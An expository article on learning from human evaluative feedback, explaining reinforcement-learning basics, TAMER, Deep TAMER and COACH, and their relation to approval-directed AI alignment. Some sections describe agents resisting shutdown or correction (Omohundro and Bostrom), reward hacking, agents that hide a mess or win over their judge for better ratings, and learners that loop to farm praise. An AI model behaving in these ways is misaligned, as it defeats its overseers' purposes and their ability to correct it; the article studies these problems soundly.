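# Learning from human evaluative feedback and its relation to approval-based AI alignment

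## Rewards, ratings and approval: the ideas needed to follow the cases

In learning from human evaluative feedback, people judge how well a computer program behaves, and the program adjusts its behaviour to get better judgements. The judgement may be a word of praise, a number, a key press or a choice between two video clips. Nobody has to show the program what to do or write instructions for it. TAMER, an early system from 2008, trains agents that choose the action for which they predict the most praise from a human trainer. Developers now train chatbots with a descendant of the method called "reinforcement learning from human feedback". Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit it with a decisive role in directing large language models toward human objectives.

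AI alignment is the related problem of making an AI system's objectives agree with those of the people it serves. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed, for safety reasons, an "approval-directed" agent, which takes whichever action it expects a human overseer to rate highest. At first sight this describes TAMER, but how similar the two are depends on details that are hard to state without the vocabulary of reinforcement learning.

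### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. The learner, called an agent, acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it observes its situation (the state), takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and ends up in a new state. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its policy, which can name one action or give each action a probability. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct. Sutton and Barto stress in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), that an action can affect later rewards as well as the next one.

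One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans and earns a point for each. In a simplified version with only two steps, the robot stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to two cans and then an empty room, so going left earns 2 points and then 0. The right door leads to a bare corridor and then four cans, so going right earns 0 points and then 4.

To choose between two such streams of reward, the agent needs a single number for each. The usual one is the discounted sum of rewards, or return:

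G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 and going right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the robot should go right. With γ = 0.5, both doors are worth 2. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so left is worth 2, right is worth 0, and the robot should go left. Sutton and Barto call an agent with a discount factor of 0 "myopic". The term describes only which rewards the agent adds up, so a myopic agent may still be very good at predicting the next reward.

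Value is the return that an agent can expect. Chance plays a part in most environments and in many policies, so the definitions use an average, written E:

V(s) = E[G, starting in state s and following the policy]

Q(s, a) = E[G, starting in s, taking action a first, then following the policy]

V is the value of a state, and Q is the value of an action in that state. If the untrained robot picks its door by tossing a coin and γ is still 0.9, Q is 2 for the left door and 3.6 for the right, and V for the hall is their average, 2.8. The agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from experience. Sutton and Barto regard this estimation as the central task of almost all the methods in their book.

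The advantage of an action is the difference between the two values:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is how much an agent gains by taking it once and then returning to its policy, compared with following the policy all along, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. For the coin-tossing robot, the right door has an advantage of 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8, and the left door −0.8. If training brings the robot to choose the right door nine times in ten, the value of the hall rises to 3.44 and the right door's advantage shrinks to 0.16. When the robot always goes right, the advantage is zero. The door still leads to the same four cans and its action value is still 3.6, but the value of the hall has risen to 3.6 too. Human praise may work in a similar way, if trainers praise a beginner generously and stop once the behavior is routine. TAMER and a later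 system, COACH, differ on this point. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as information about action values, while COACH treats it as information about advantages.

### Four ways to tell an agent what to do

Someone had to set the points for cans. Traditionally, a designer writes a reward function by hand, a formula that gives a number for every state and action. This is easy for a board game, where a win can earn +1 and a loss −1. Elsewhere, small choices in the reward matter a good deal. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture them at the cost of losing the game. They also set an exercise about a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and shows no improvement however long it trains. An escape after ten steps and an escape after ten thousand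 both total 1, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze fixes this.

For a household robot or a car in city traffic, there is no obvious repair of this kind. An agent that optimises a flawed formula hard enough may also find behaviour that scores well but defeats the purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. Designers respond by writing a reward, watching what the agent learns, and writing another if they dislike the result. Human judgement of behaviour therefore still shapes what the agent learns, but slowly and indirectly.

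An agent can also learn from demonstrations. A person performs the task, and the agent either copies the actions or infers a reward function that would explain them. Inferring the reward function is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Sutton and Barto give the extreme case of a reward that is equal for all states and actions, which makes every policy equally good. Demonstrations also require someone who can do the task well. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the resulting agents have difficulty outperforming their demonstrators, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

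Ratings and comparisons are forms of evaluative feedback, and they require less of the person, who only has to watch and judge. A rating judges one piece of behaviour on its own, for example as "good", "bad" or 7 out of 10. It can be quite detailed, but the scale has no fixed reference point, so using it consistently is entirely up to the rater. A comparison puts two pieces of behaviour side by side and asks which is better. Kaufmann and colleagues find comparisons generally easier to give than ratings and less subject to bias and inconsistency, but comparisons provide less information. A choice between two clips shows which one the person preferred but not how strongly or why, and a learner can easily credit the wrong feature of the preferred clip. Comparisons also need two pieces of behaviour that are similar enough to compare, which is a problem when the task or the starting point changes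 between attempts.

The trainer's rating can serve as the agent's reward as soon as it arrives, but then a person must be present throughout, and the agent can learn only as fast as that person responds. Alternatively, researchers can collect human judgements and fit a reward model to them, a function that predicts how a person would evaluate a behaviour. The agent can then practise at machine speed, with the model scoring behaviour that no person has seen. However, the agent is then optimising a prediction of human judgement, which can be wrong about behaviour nobody has checked.

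### Why a fixed goal looked dangerous

By the early 2010s several writers on AI safety had come to see a danger in the pursuit of any fixed goal, not only in badly written rewards. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so if it is capable enough, it has reason to resist being switched off, to protect its goal from alteration and to gather resources. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) extends the argument to almost any final goal that reaches into the future, even calculating digits of pi. An agent is more likely to achieve such a goal if it continues to exist, keeps the goal unchanged and acquires resources, so it has reason to resist correction even when the goal is mistaken. The can robot shows that this argument depends on the agent valuing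 future reward. If someone plans to switch it off after its first step, a robot heading for the right door stands to lose 3.6 at γ = 0.9 and nothing at γ = 0. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), by the Utrecht research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that an algorithm pursues its goal only within the search space its makers defined, so a program that can only move chess pieces has no way to protect its plug. This is true of the chess programs of the time, but Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind far more capable systems with a much wider choice of actions.

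### Who judges, what they judge, and how far ahead the learner looks

An approval-directed agent chooses each action based on an overseer's opinion of that action, rather than to pursue an outcome of its own. "Approval" is a loose term, so two designers who use it may be building quite different systems.

Approval can come from different kinds of judge. In a machine-learning experiment, the judge is typically a trainer at a screen who reacts within seconds to what has just happened. In a safety proposal, it can be an idealised figure. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of Christiano's text, describes an overseer who would take part only in a hypothetical rating process and could think about each decision for a very long time. No one ever collects most of those ratings, so the agent has to estimate them. The judge can also be a paid rater, a user of a product, or a reward model standing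 in for any of these people. It matters what the judge knows and whether the agent can influence the judge.

Methods also differ in what the person judges, which can be a single action, a clip of several seconds, or an outcome, however it was reached. Suppose the robot comes back with four cans, two of which were still full when it took them from somebody's desk. Someone judging the outcome who sees only the cans would approve, but someone judging actions who saw the robot take them from the desk would not. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that longer stretches of behaviour give people more context but leave the agent to work out which earlier action the judgement refers to, a problem called credit assignment. Judging single steps largely removes this problem, but people find it tedious. A person can also judge a single action before the agent carries it out, which matters for safety.

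Finally, the learner may add up future judgements or, if it is myopic, look only at the next one. The effect depends on the judge. If the judge simply counts cans, stepping into the bare corridor earns a 0, so a myopic robot goes left and misses the larger haul. But if the judge knows what lies at the end of the corridor and rates the step at 3.6, its full value, the same robot goes right, because the next rating already takes the later cans into account.

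With a judge of this second kind, adding up ratings can lead the robot to the wrong choice. If there are five cans behind the left door instead of two, left is the better choice, by 5 to 3.6. The judge rates the doors accordingly, and the myopic robot goes left. A robot with γ = 0.9 that treats the ratings as ordinary rewards counts 3.6 for entering the corridor, then adds 0.9 × 4 for the rating it gets on picking up the cans, for a total of 7.2. It goes the wrong way because it has counted the four cans twice. Anyone who trains an agent on human feedback therefore has to decide whether a rating means "this step was good in itself" or "this step was good, all things considered", and trainers rarely say which they mean.

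The learner's horizon also matters because an agent that adds up future judgements can gain by changing the conditions under which people will judge it. For example, hiding a mess or winning the judge over now can improve every later rating. A myopic learner, which counts only the next judgement, gains nothing from better ratings later. But it can still exploit an error in the next judgement by choosing an action that only looks good.

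TAMER and its successors form one side of the comparison, and Christiano's proposal and its successors form the other. The comparison is about how each side settled these matters and why. The reasons need as much attention as the designs, because a design choice made to save a trainer's time can look identical on paper to one made to guard against an agent that plans around its overseer. Another question is whether the safety researchers took ideas from the earlier experiments or arrived at them independently, and the evidence for this is what the papers and posts cite and acknowledge. Some of the assumptions on both sides can also be tested. People can judge inconsistently, overseers can miss what an agent has done, and a learner designed to be myopic may not behave as the theory predicts. Researchers tested several of these points between 2020 and 2026.

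## TAMER: agents that choose the action a trainer is predicted to praise

TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") began as a way to teach a computer to play Tetris. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch the game and press one key for moves they liked and another for moves they disliked. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) extended the method to tasks that move too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. Knox and Stone wanted agents to learn with less trial and error. A self-driving car can't learn by crashing repeatedly, and most people who could point out its mistakes can't program.

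A TAMER agent gets no reward from its environment. In Tetris it does not receive its score, and the trainer's praise defines which moves are correct. The experimenters still recorded the score, and they asked trainers to aim for a high one so that they could measure the results.

### From a key press to the next action

The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s. In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a piece. The agent describes each placement by a list of numbers f, called features, that record how it would change the board. The prediction is a weighted sum of these features, w·f, and all the weights start at zero. At every time step the agent goes through the same loop:

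1. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the last step to get a number h, positive for praise and negative for criticism. Repeated presses make the signal stronger.
2. If h is zero, it leaves the weights alone, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.
3. Otherwise it compares h with its prediction and changes the weights to reduce the error: w ← w + α(h − w·f)f, where α is a small step size.
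4. It observes the new state, computes Ĥ for every available action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the model predicts 0.5 for a placement and the trainer presses the praise key twice, so h is 2 if each press counts as 1. The error is 1.5, and the weights shift so that the model predicts higher values for similar placements. Because the step size is small and training is short, the predictions may never reach the values the trainer gives. This doesn't matter as long as the agent ranks the actions in each state as the trainer would, because it always takes the top-ranked one.

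Most reinforcement learners need to try some actions at random to discover good ones, but Knox and Stone found that TAMER usually didn't. When a trainer keeps criticising an action, the agent predicts less praise for it and eventually switches to another, so criticism leads the agent to explore. However, the agent may never try a good action that the trainer doesn't know about.

In Tetris, the agent places less than one piece per second, so the trainer can judge each placement while the next piece falls. In Mountain Car, the second test task, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds and takes several more actions before the trainer can press a key. Even a half-second delay therefore creates a credit assignment problem, because it is hard to tell which action the feedback is for.

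TAMER models the trainer's reaction delay as a probability distribution. Each recent time step receives a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. Suppose the trainer presses a key just as a time step ends. That step began only 0.15 seconds ago, too recently for the trainer to be reacting to it, so it gets no credit. The step before it ran from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds ago, which overlaps with 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second window, so it gets 25%. The two steps before that get 37.5% each. The agent blends the features of these steps in the same proportions and treats the trainer's feedback, h, as feedback on the blend.

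A uniform window only crudely approximates human reaction times. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, suggested a gamma distribution, a curve that rises steeply and then tails off slowly. They took its shape from a 1984 psychology experiment that measured how long people need to search a display and press a button. With either distribution, the agent will sometimes credit the wrong action, but it divides the credit for each key press among several recent actions instead of assigning it all to one.

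### Why TAMER looks only one judgement ahead

TAMER is close to ordinary reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone published a method for converting Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns action values from reward, into a TAMER agent. The main changes are to set the discount factor to 0, replace the environment's reward with the trainer's feedback, always choose the highest-valued action, and skip the update when the trainer gives no feedback. The resulting agent uses supervised learning to fit a function to labelled examples, where the examples are its actions and the labels come from the trainer's feedback.

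Knox and Stone justify this approach by assuming that a trainer's feedback already takes the future into account. In checkers, the environment's reward is typically zero until the last move, but a trainer who understands the game can criticise a bad move immediately, even if it loses no pieces yet, because the trainer sees where it will lead. Knox and Stone therefore regard summing such feedback over time as unnecessary computation. As the can robot showed, summing can also lead to the wrong choice.

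Knox and colleagues give further reasons for keeping human feedback separate from environmental reward. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends only on the current step, but a trainer's feedback arrives late and refers to earlier steps. Trainers also change their standards as the learner improves. Someone teaching a dog to touch a circle on a wall first rewards it for approaching the wall and later only for touching the circle. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend learning methods that can adapt to such changes. Adding the two signals together would also require deciding how many game points a key press is worth, and the sum would no longer be a direct judgement of a recent action.

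They presented these ideas as conjectures, supported mainly by TAMER's success in Tetris. They also conjectured that trainers react to what they expect an agent to do as well as to what it has done, like an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal with a simulated kitchen, 15 of 18 trainers gave rewards for objects that the agent had not yet handled. TAMER credits only past actions, so it would attach such feedback to the wrong behaviour. The Mountain Car instructions, which Knox and Stone published with their results, accordingly told trainers not to reward anything that hadn't happened yet and to give consistent and immediate feedback. TAMER's results therefore come from people coached to give the kind of feedback it needs, and are weaker evidence about what people do unprompted.

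### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents. At least a quarter of the trainers in each task did not know how to program, and the experimenters told nobody how the agent learned. They offered the best trainer a prize. In Tetris, each person did two practice runs before the one that counted, which took about 15 minutes. The experimenters suggested that trainers criticise anything that was part of a bad pattern of play. If the agent wasn't making a move the trainer wanted, they suggested giving little praise until it made the move, then praising it heavily.

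By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own score:

| Learner | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
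| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was by far the fastest to reach a decent level of play, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. TAMER's final performance was limited partly because most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying that they didn't think they could make the agent any better. A program that learns from the score can keep improving for thousands of games without taking up anyone's time.

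In Mountain Car, a car has to reach the top of a hill too steep to climb directly, so it must rock back and forth between two slopes to gain speed. It scores −1 for every time step until it arrives. The trainers first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. Each then trained three agents for 20 episodes, or trips to the goal, and the first agent counted as practice. For comparison, Knox and Stone ran two Sarsa agents that learned from the score, one with settings tuned for the first 3 episodes and the other for 20.

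On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the first Sarsa agent. They also beat the second for five episodes, after which the two were about level. Results varied a good deal with the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers outperformed both Sarsa agents throughout, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the second. Programming knowledge seemed to make little difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. If anything, the comparison favored Sarsa, because its learning curve leaves out the experience used to tune it, which took fifty or more rounds of adjustments, each with its own test runs.

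### Combining praise with the game's own score

If human feedback helps most at the start and environmental reward helps most later, an agent could use both. Knox and Stone tested this idea under the name TAMER+RL in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They describe human feedback as rich in information but flawed, because trainers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Environmental reward is poor in information but flawless in that it defines success.

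They took two finished reward models from the Mountain Car study, one from a trainer near the middle of the group and one from the best trainer. Each model then guided a Sarsa agent, which also received the normal reward, over 500 episodes. They tried eight ways of combining the two signals and repeated each experiment at least 30 times. The most effective method uses the human model only when the agent chooses an action:

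a = argmax [Q(s, a) + k·Ĥ(s, a)]

Here argmax means "the action that maximizes", Q is the action value the agent learns from environmental reward, and k is the weight of the trainer's opinion. The weight shrinks by 2% after each episode, so about 13% is left after 100 episodes. The trainer's opinion influences which actions the agent tries early on but is never part of its estimate of Q, and the effect of any mistakes in that opinion fades as the weight shrinks.

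Two other methods that gradually reduce TAMER's influence also did well. One lets the TAMER agent choose the action with a probability that declines over time, and the other adds the predicted praise to the reward with a declining weight. With the typical trainer's model, all three methods beat both Sarsa and TAMER on their own, over the whole run and over the last 100 episodes. With the best trainer's model, TAMER alone did so well that only the first two methods beat it over the whole run. Almost all of the successful combinations also outperformed Sarsa when it had 1,000 episodes to learn in, so Sarsa did worse not only because it learned more slowly.

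The gains depended on the values the agent started with. Designers often start a reinforcement learner with high values for every action, so that it tries them all and lowers the values of those that turn out worse than expected. This works against a trainer's advice, because as the agent takes the recommended actions, their values fall to realistic levels, and the bad actions it hasn't tried look better by comparison. Most combinations did much better when Knox and Stone started the agent with low values instead.

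One of the failed methods gave the agent a bonus for moving to better states, rating each state by the highest praise predicted for any action there. The bonus hardly helped. Knox and Stone infer that trainers' feedback indicates which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better. An action value, as defined in the previous section, would contain both kinds of information, whereas an advantage contains only the first. The result is therefore evidence against treating praise literally as an action value. It isn't decisive, because the trainers had been working with TAMER, which doesn't use comparisons between states, and they may have adapted to it.

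### How adding up praise can keep an agent from its goal

Several earlier projects with human trainers also discounted future reward heavily, though less than TAMER did. They used discount factors of 0.7 or 0.75, whereas designers who write a reward function by hand rarely choose one below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) connect this pattern with trainers' habit of praising more than they criticise. They reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. All but one had given more praise than criticism, and the exception had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers had given more praise than criticism even to agents that could not clear ten lines in a game.

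A small example shows how generous feedback can do harm. A corridor has three states, numbered 1 to 3. The agent starts in state 1, and the episode ends when it reaches state 3. The trainer wants it to get there, and gives +1 for each step to the right and −0.5 for each step to the left.

A myopic learner has no difficulty. In state 2 it compares +1 for going right with −0.5 for going left, goes right and reaches the goal on its second step. A learner that adds up future feedback has another option, which is to step back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever. From state 1, the two plans are worth:

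Goal: 1 + γ

Loop: 1 − 0.5γ + γ² − 0.5γ³ + … = (1 − 0.5γ) / (1 − γ²)

At a discount factor of 0.99, going to the goal is worth 1.99 and the loop is worth about 25. Each round trip earns a net 0.5 before discounting and the agent can repeat it indefinitely, while reaching the goal ends the praise. The agent faces the choice in state 2, where stepping right earns 1 and looping is worth (γ − 0.5) / (1 − γ²). The loop is better when γ² + γ > 1.5, or when the discount factor is above about 0.82.

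The trainer in this example has praised every step in the right direction and criticised every step in the wrong one. Harsher criticism would solve the problem, since at −1 for a step to the left, a round trip no longer yields a net reward. A larger reward at the goal could also work, but at a discount factor of 0.99, the reward for the final step would have to be about 25 times the usual praise. Without discounting, no finite reward would be enough.

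Knox and Stone named such loops "positive circuits" in an earlier conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. To look for them in real feedback, they reused the reward models of all 19 Mountain Car trainers and had Sarsa agents maximise the predicted praise at different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 agents ended up with the worst score the test allowed, and with 0.99, 18 did. The worse the agents did at the task, the more predicted praise they tended to collect. However, the trainers had given this feedback to myopic agents and might have behaved differently with far-sighted ones.

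A second experiment addressed this objection by having people train far-sighted agents directly. Knox and Stone recruited workers online to teach a simulated robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps. Each person trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agents used a new algorithm, VI-TAMER, which learns a model of the trainer's feedback as before but then treats the model as a reward function and plans ahead with it. It updated its plan about 40 times per step, so its behavior was always close to optimal for the feedback it predicted. If such an agent fails, the failure is therefore probably caused by the objective rather than by slow learning.

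The success rate fell as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.0006), but the experiment was too small to show a difference between 0 and 0.7. Of the 42 trainers with usable sessions, 35 created at least one positive circuit. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most trainers gave more criticism than praise, which is unusual, and the agents that reached the goal tended to have harsher trainers. One trainer, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, complained that only the punishment key had any effect.

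### Making a longer horizon work

In these experiments, the goal was unattractive because reaching it ended the praise. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) changed the maze so that the agent experienced reaching the water as a move back to the start, where it could earn more praise. The same change makes the far-sighted learner in the corridor prefer stepping right to looping. If stepping right from state 2 leads back to state 1, an agent that always steps right earns 1 point per step forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is worth 100, compared with about 25 for the loop. In any task that never ends, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a trainer who is equally generous with every action does no harm.

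With this change, agents with discount factors below 1 all did about equally well, and those at 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. The longer horizon also had an advantage that the success rate didn't measure. Knox and Stone took the 19 agents that had fully learned the task at 0.99 and started them from ten squares off the usual route. Eighteen found the water from all ten. Some may have visited those squares during training, but a second test was harder to pass from memory. Knox and Stone blocked the route just before the goal, and 9 of the 19 agents found a way round. Only one agent at 0.9 and one at 1 did so, and none below 0.9.

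A myopic agent learns only which step the trainer likes in each square, which doesn't help once the route is closed. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that myopia forces the trainer to micromanage. A far-sighted agent can work out some of the steps for itself, and might in principle find a better route than its trainer had in mind.

The method relied on planning over the entire maze, which is impossible in tasks with very many states. When Knox and Stone switched to a planner that concentrated on squares near the agent, the median time to first reach the water rose from 70 steps to 250. They again attribute this to the trainers' generosity. Praise raised the value of familiar squares while unexplored ones kept their initial value of zero, so the agent preferred to stay where it was.

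Knox and Stone then added a pit for the agent to avoid and tested two versions of the maze task, one continuing and one that ended when the agent reached the water or the pit. In the second version, agents with the weaker planner reached the water more reliably than those with the nearly optimal one. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was worse at finding positive circuits, in which case poor optimisation partly protected the agents from a bad objective.

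They advised using myopic learning in practical applications and studying longer horizons as a research problem. Their case for myopia was practical, resting on the generosity of trainers and the difficulty of planning in large tasks, whereas Christiano's similar-looking proposal was motivated by safety.

### Deep TAMER

The original TAMER needed a designer to supply useful features, such as the numbers that describe a Tetris board. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network so that an agent could learn from screen pixels. They kept the discount factor at 0 and tested the agent on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

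The agent sees the two most recent frames, which together contain 51,200 pixel values. A few minutes of key presses would be far too little feedback for learning to interpret so many numbers. So before any human training, the researchers used images from random play to train a network that compresses each pair of frames into 100 numbers and reconstructs the frames from them, which requires no human feedback. They then froze the compressing part and trained only a small network on top of it to predict the trainer's reactions.

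The second way to make do with little feedback was to use each piece many times. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 time steps, or on the order of 1,000 signals in a session. The agent stored all of them, along with the actions they might refer to, and trained on samples from this store every 10 steps. It also updated immediately whenever new feedback arrived, so that trainers could see an effect. For credit assignment, it assumed that feedback came 0.2 to 4 seconds after the action it referred to, a much wider window than the one for Mountain Car.

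Nine people each played two games, practised training an agent for 10 minutes, and then trained a new one for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and passed a professional game tester's score by the end of the session. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did, which is possible because judging a shot takes less skill than making it. Another five people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful.

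Two deep reinforcement learning systems, Double DQN and A3C, also made no progress in 15 minutes. Even after full training of between 50 and 100 million steps, neither played well. Warnell and colleagues think the game's reward is probably too sparse for them. Bowling was therefore unusually well suited to human feedback, because the score was hard to learn from and a person could judge each shot within seconds. Results from this one game can't establish how well the method would work where the consequences of an action take longer to appear.

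Deep TAMER stores old feedback and trains on it alongside new feedback. This is efficient if, as Warnell and colleagues assume, the trainer follows one hidden function of state and action throughout. But Knox and colleagues had conjectured that trainers expect more of an agent as it improves, and the designers of COACH make this argument against TAMER. If so, praise from early in training can mislead the agent later.

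## COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

Until 2017, the idea that trainers expect more of a learner as it improves was mostly conjecture. Several experiments had found that trainers give less praise as training goes on, but fatigue could also explain that. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would praise an action in one learner but criticise the same action in another because of how each had behaved before. Fatigue could not explain such a difference. The researchers found this effect, called such feedback policy-dependent, and built a learning algorithm around it, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans").

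### One step, three reactions

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a small grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without touching the green squares. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog first stepped left, away from the goal, then took a needlessly long route. A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green.

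Participants learned in advance which kind of dog they had and saw an example of its behaviour. They then trained it for three rounds, rating every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels such as scolding and treats, and "do nothing" at zero. The dog in fact followed a script. It was bad, alright or good for the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, and alright for everyone in the third. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the ratings for the first step of the third round, when every dog moved left.

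| Dog's behaviour in rounds 1 and 2 | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog is improving | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright, so the dog is steady | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good, so the dog is getting worse | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers of improving dogs tended to reward the step, while trainers of steady or worsening dogs tended to punish it. The improving group's ratings differed from those of each other group (p < 0.01), but the steady and worsening groups' ratings did not differ detectably from each other. Individual ratings varied widely. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

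They concluded that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the opening steps of the bad, alright and good routes have action values of 0, 4 and 10. For a dog that always takes the bad route, the starting square is worth 0, so the alright route's opening step, to the left, has an advantage of 4. For a dog that always takes the good route, the square is worth 10 and the same step has an advantage of −6. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues show that this reversal happens whatever the numbers, provided the action lies between the worst and the best. They also point out that the advantage matches what behaviour analysts teach animal trainers, which is to praise large improvements most, praise less once a habit has formed, and reward a half-right action at first but punish it later.

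The steady dog fits the advantage formula less well. It always steps left, so the advantage of that step is 0, yet it received the lowest average rating of the three dogs. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a thesis by one of the designers of COACH, suggests that trainers grow disappointed with a learner that stays at the same level. That may be true, but the advantage formula has no term for disappointment. The experiment is good evidence that ratings depend on a learner's history, but weaker evidence that they follow this formula.

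### From a rating to a change in behaviour

TAMER learns to predict praise and takes the action with the highest prediction. COACH makes no predictions about the trainer. It has a policy that gives each action a probability, controlled by a list of adjustable numbers θ, and every piece of feedback f changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α is a small step size. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in θ that raises log π(a|s), and therefore the probability of the action, fastest. Praise therefore makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves θ unchanged.

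Suppose the can robot from the first section chooses its door by a coin toss, and its trainer gives the right door feedback equal to its advantage, 0.8. In a common type of policy, each door has a preference score, and the probabilities depend on the difference between the scores. With a step size of 0.5, the update raises the right door's score by 0.2 and lowers the other's by 0.2. The probability of going right rises from 50% to about 60%.

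COACH takes its name from actor-critic methods, in which one part of a program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates whether they turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, a person replaces the critic.

For fast tasks, MacGlashan and colleagues added two devices to deal with timing. A fixed delay of d steps allows for the trainer's reaction time, which they put at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. An eligibility trace, e, keeps a fading record of recent actions so that feedback can affect more than one of them:

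e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s), for the action taken d steps ago

θ ← θ + α · f · e

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades and how far ahead the agent looks. Apart from the delay, each action gets credit for the feedback that follows it in the proportions 1, λ, λ² and so on, just as a return weights rewards by powers of the discount factor. COACH is myopic about feedback when λ = 0 and adds it up over a long stretch when λ is near 1. Summing feedback this way led agents into endless loops in Knox and Stone's experiments.

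COACH relies on its trainer to prevent such loops. A trainer whose feedback reflects the advantage stops praising steps once they are routine, so an agent that repeats a loop soon gets no praise for it.

### Why COACH converges, and to what

The proof that COACH converges treats it as a way of climbing a slope. Let ρ be the return the agent can expect from its starting state, measured by the reward the trainer cares about, whether or not anyone has written that reward down. The argument has five steps:

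1. A 1999 theorem by Sutton and others gives the gradient of ρ, the direction in which to change θ to raise it fastest: ∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a). Here d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted.
2. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the inner sum is an average over the actions the agent takes. An agent that visits states in proportion to d(s) and draws its actions from its policy can therefore estimate the gradient, up to a constant factor, by computing ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) as it goes along.
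3. Replacing Q(s, a) with the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), leaves this average unchanged. The probabilities in any state add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0, and V(s), which is the same for every action, drops out.
4. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, then f · ∇log π(a|s) points along the gradient on average. Single ratings can be too high or too low as long as the errors cancel out.
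5. An agent that keeps taking such steps, with a step size that shrinks at a suitable rate, ends up where the gradient is zero.

This guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. A very different policy might be far better. For example, a dog could settle on a long detour if every small shift toward the short route first took it across the grass. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) add in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that methods of this kind can stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although some changes would still help.

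The argument also relies on demanding assumptions about the trainer. Advantages depend on the learner's policy, so to rate an action exactly, the trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues put it. In practice, people have to infer the policy from what the learner does. They must also judge correctly where each action leads, because errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel out.

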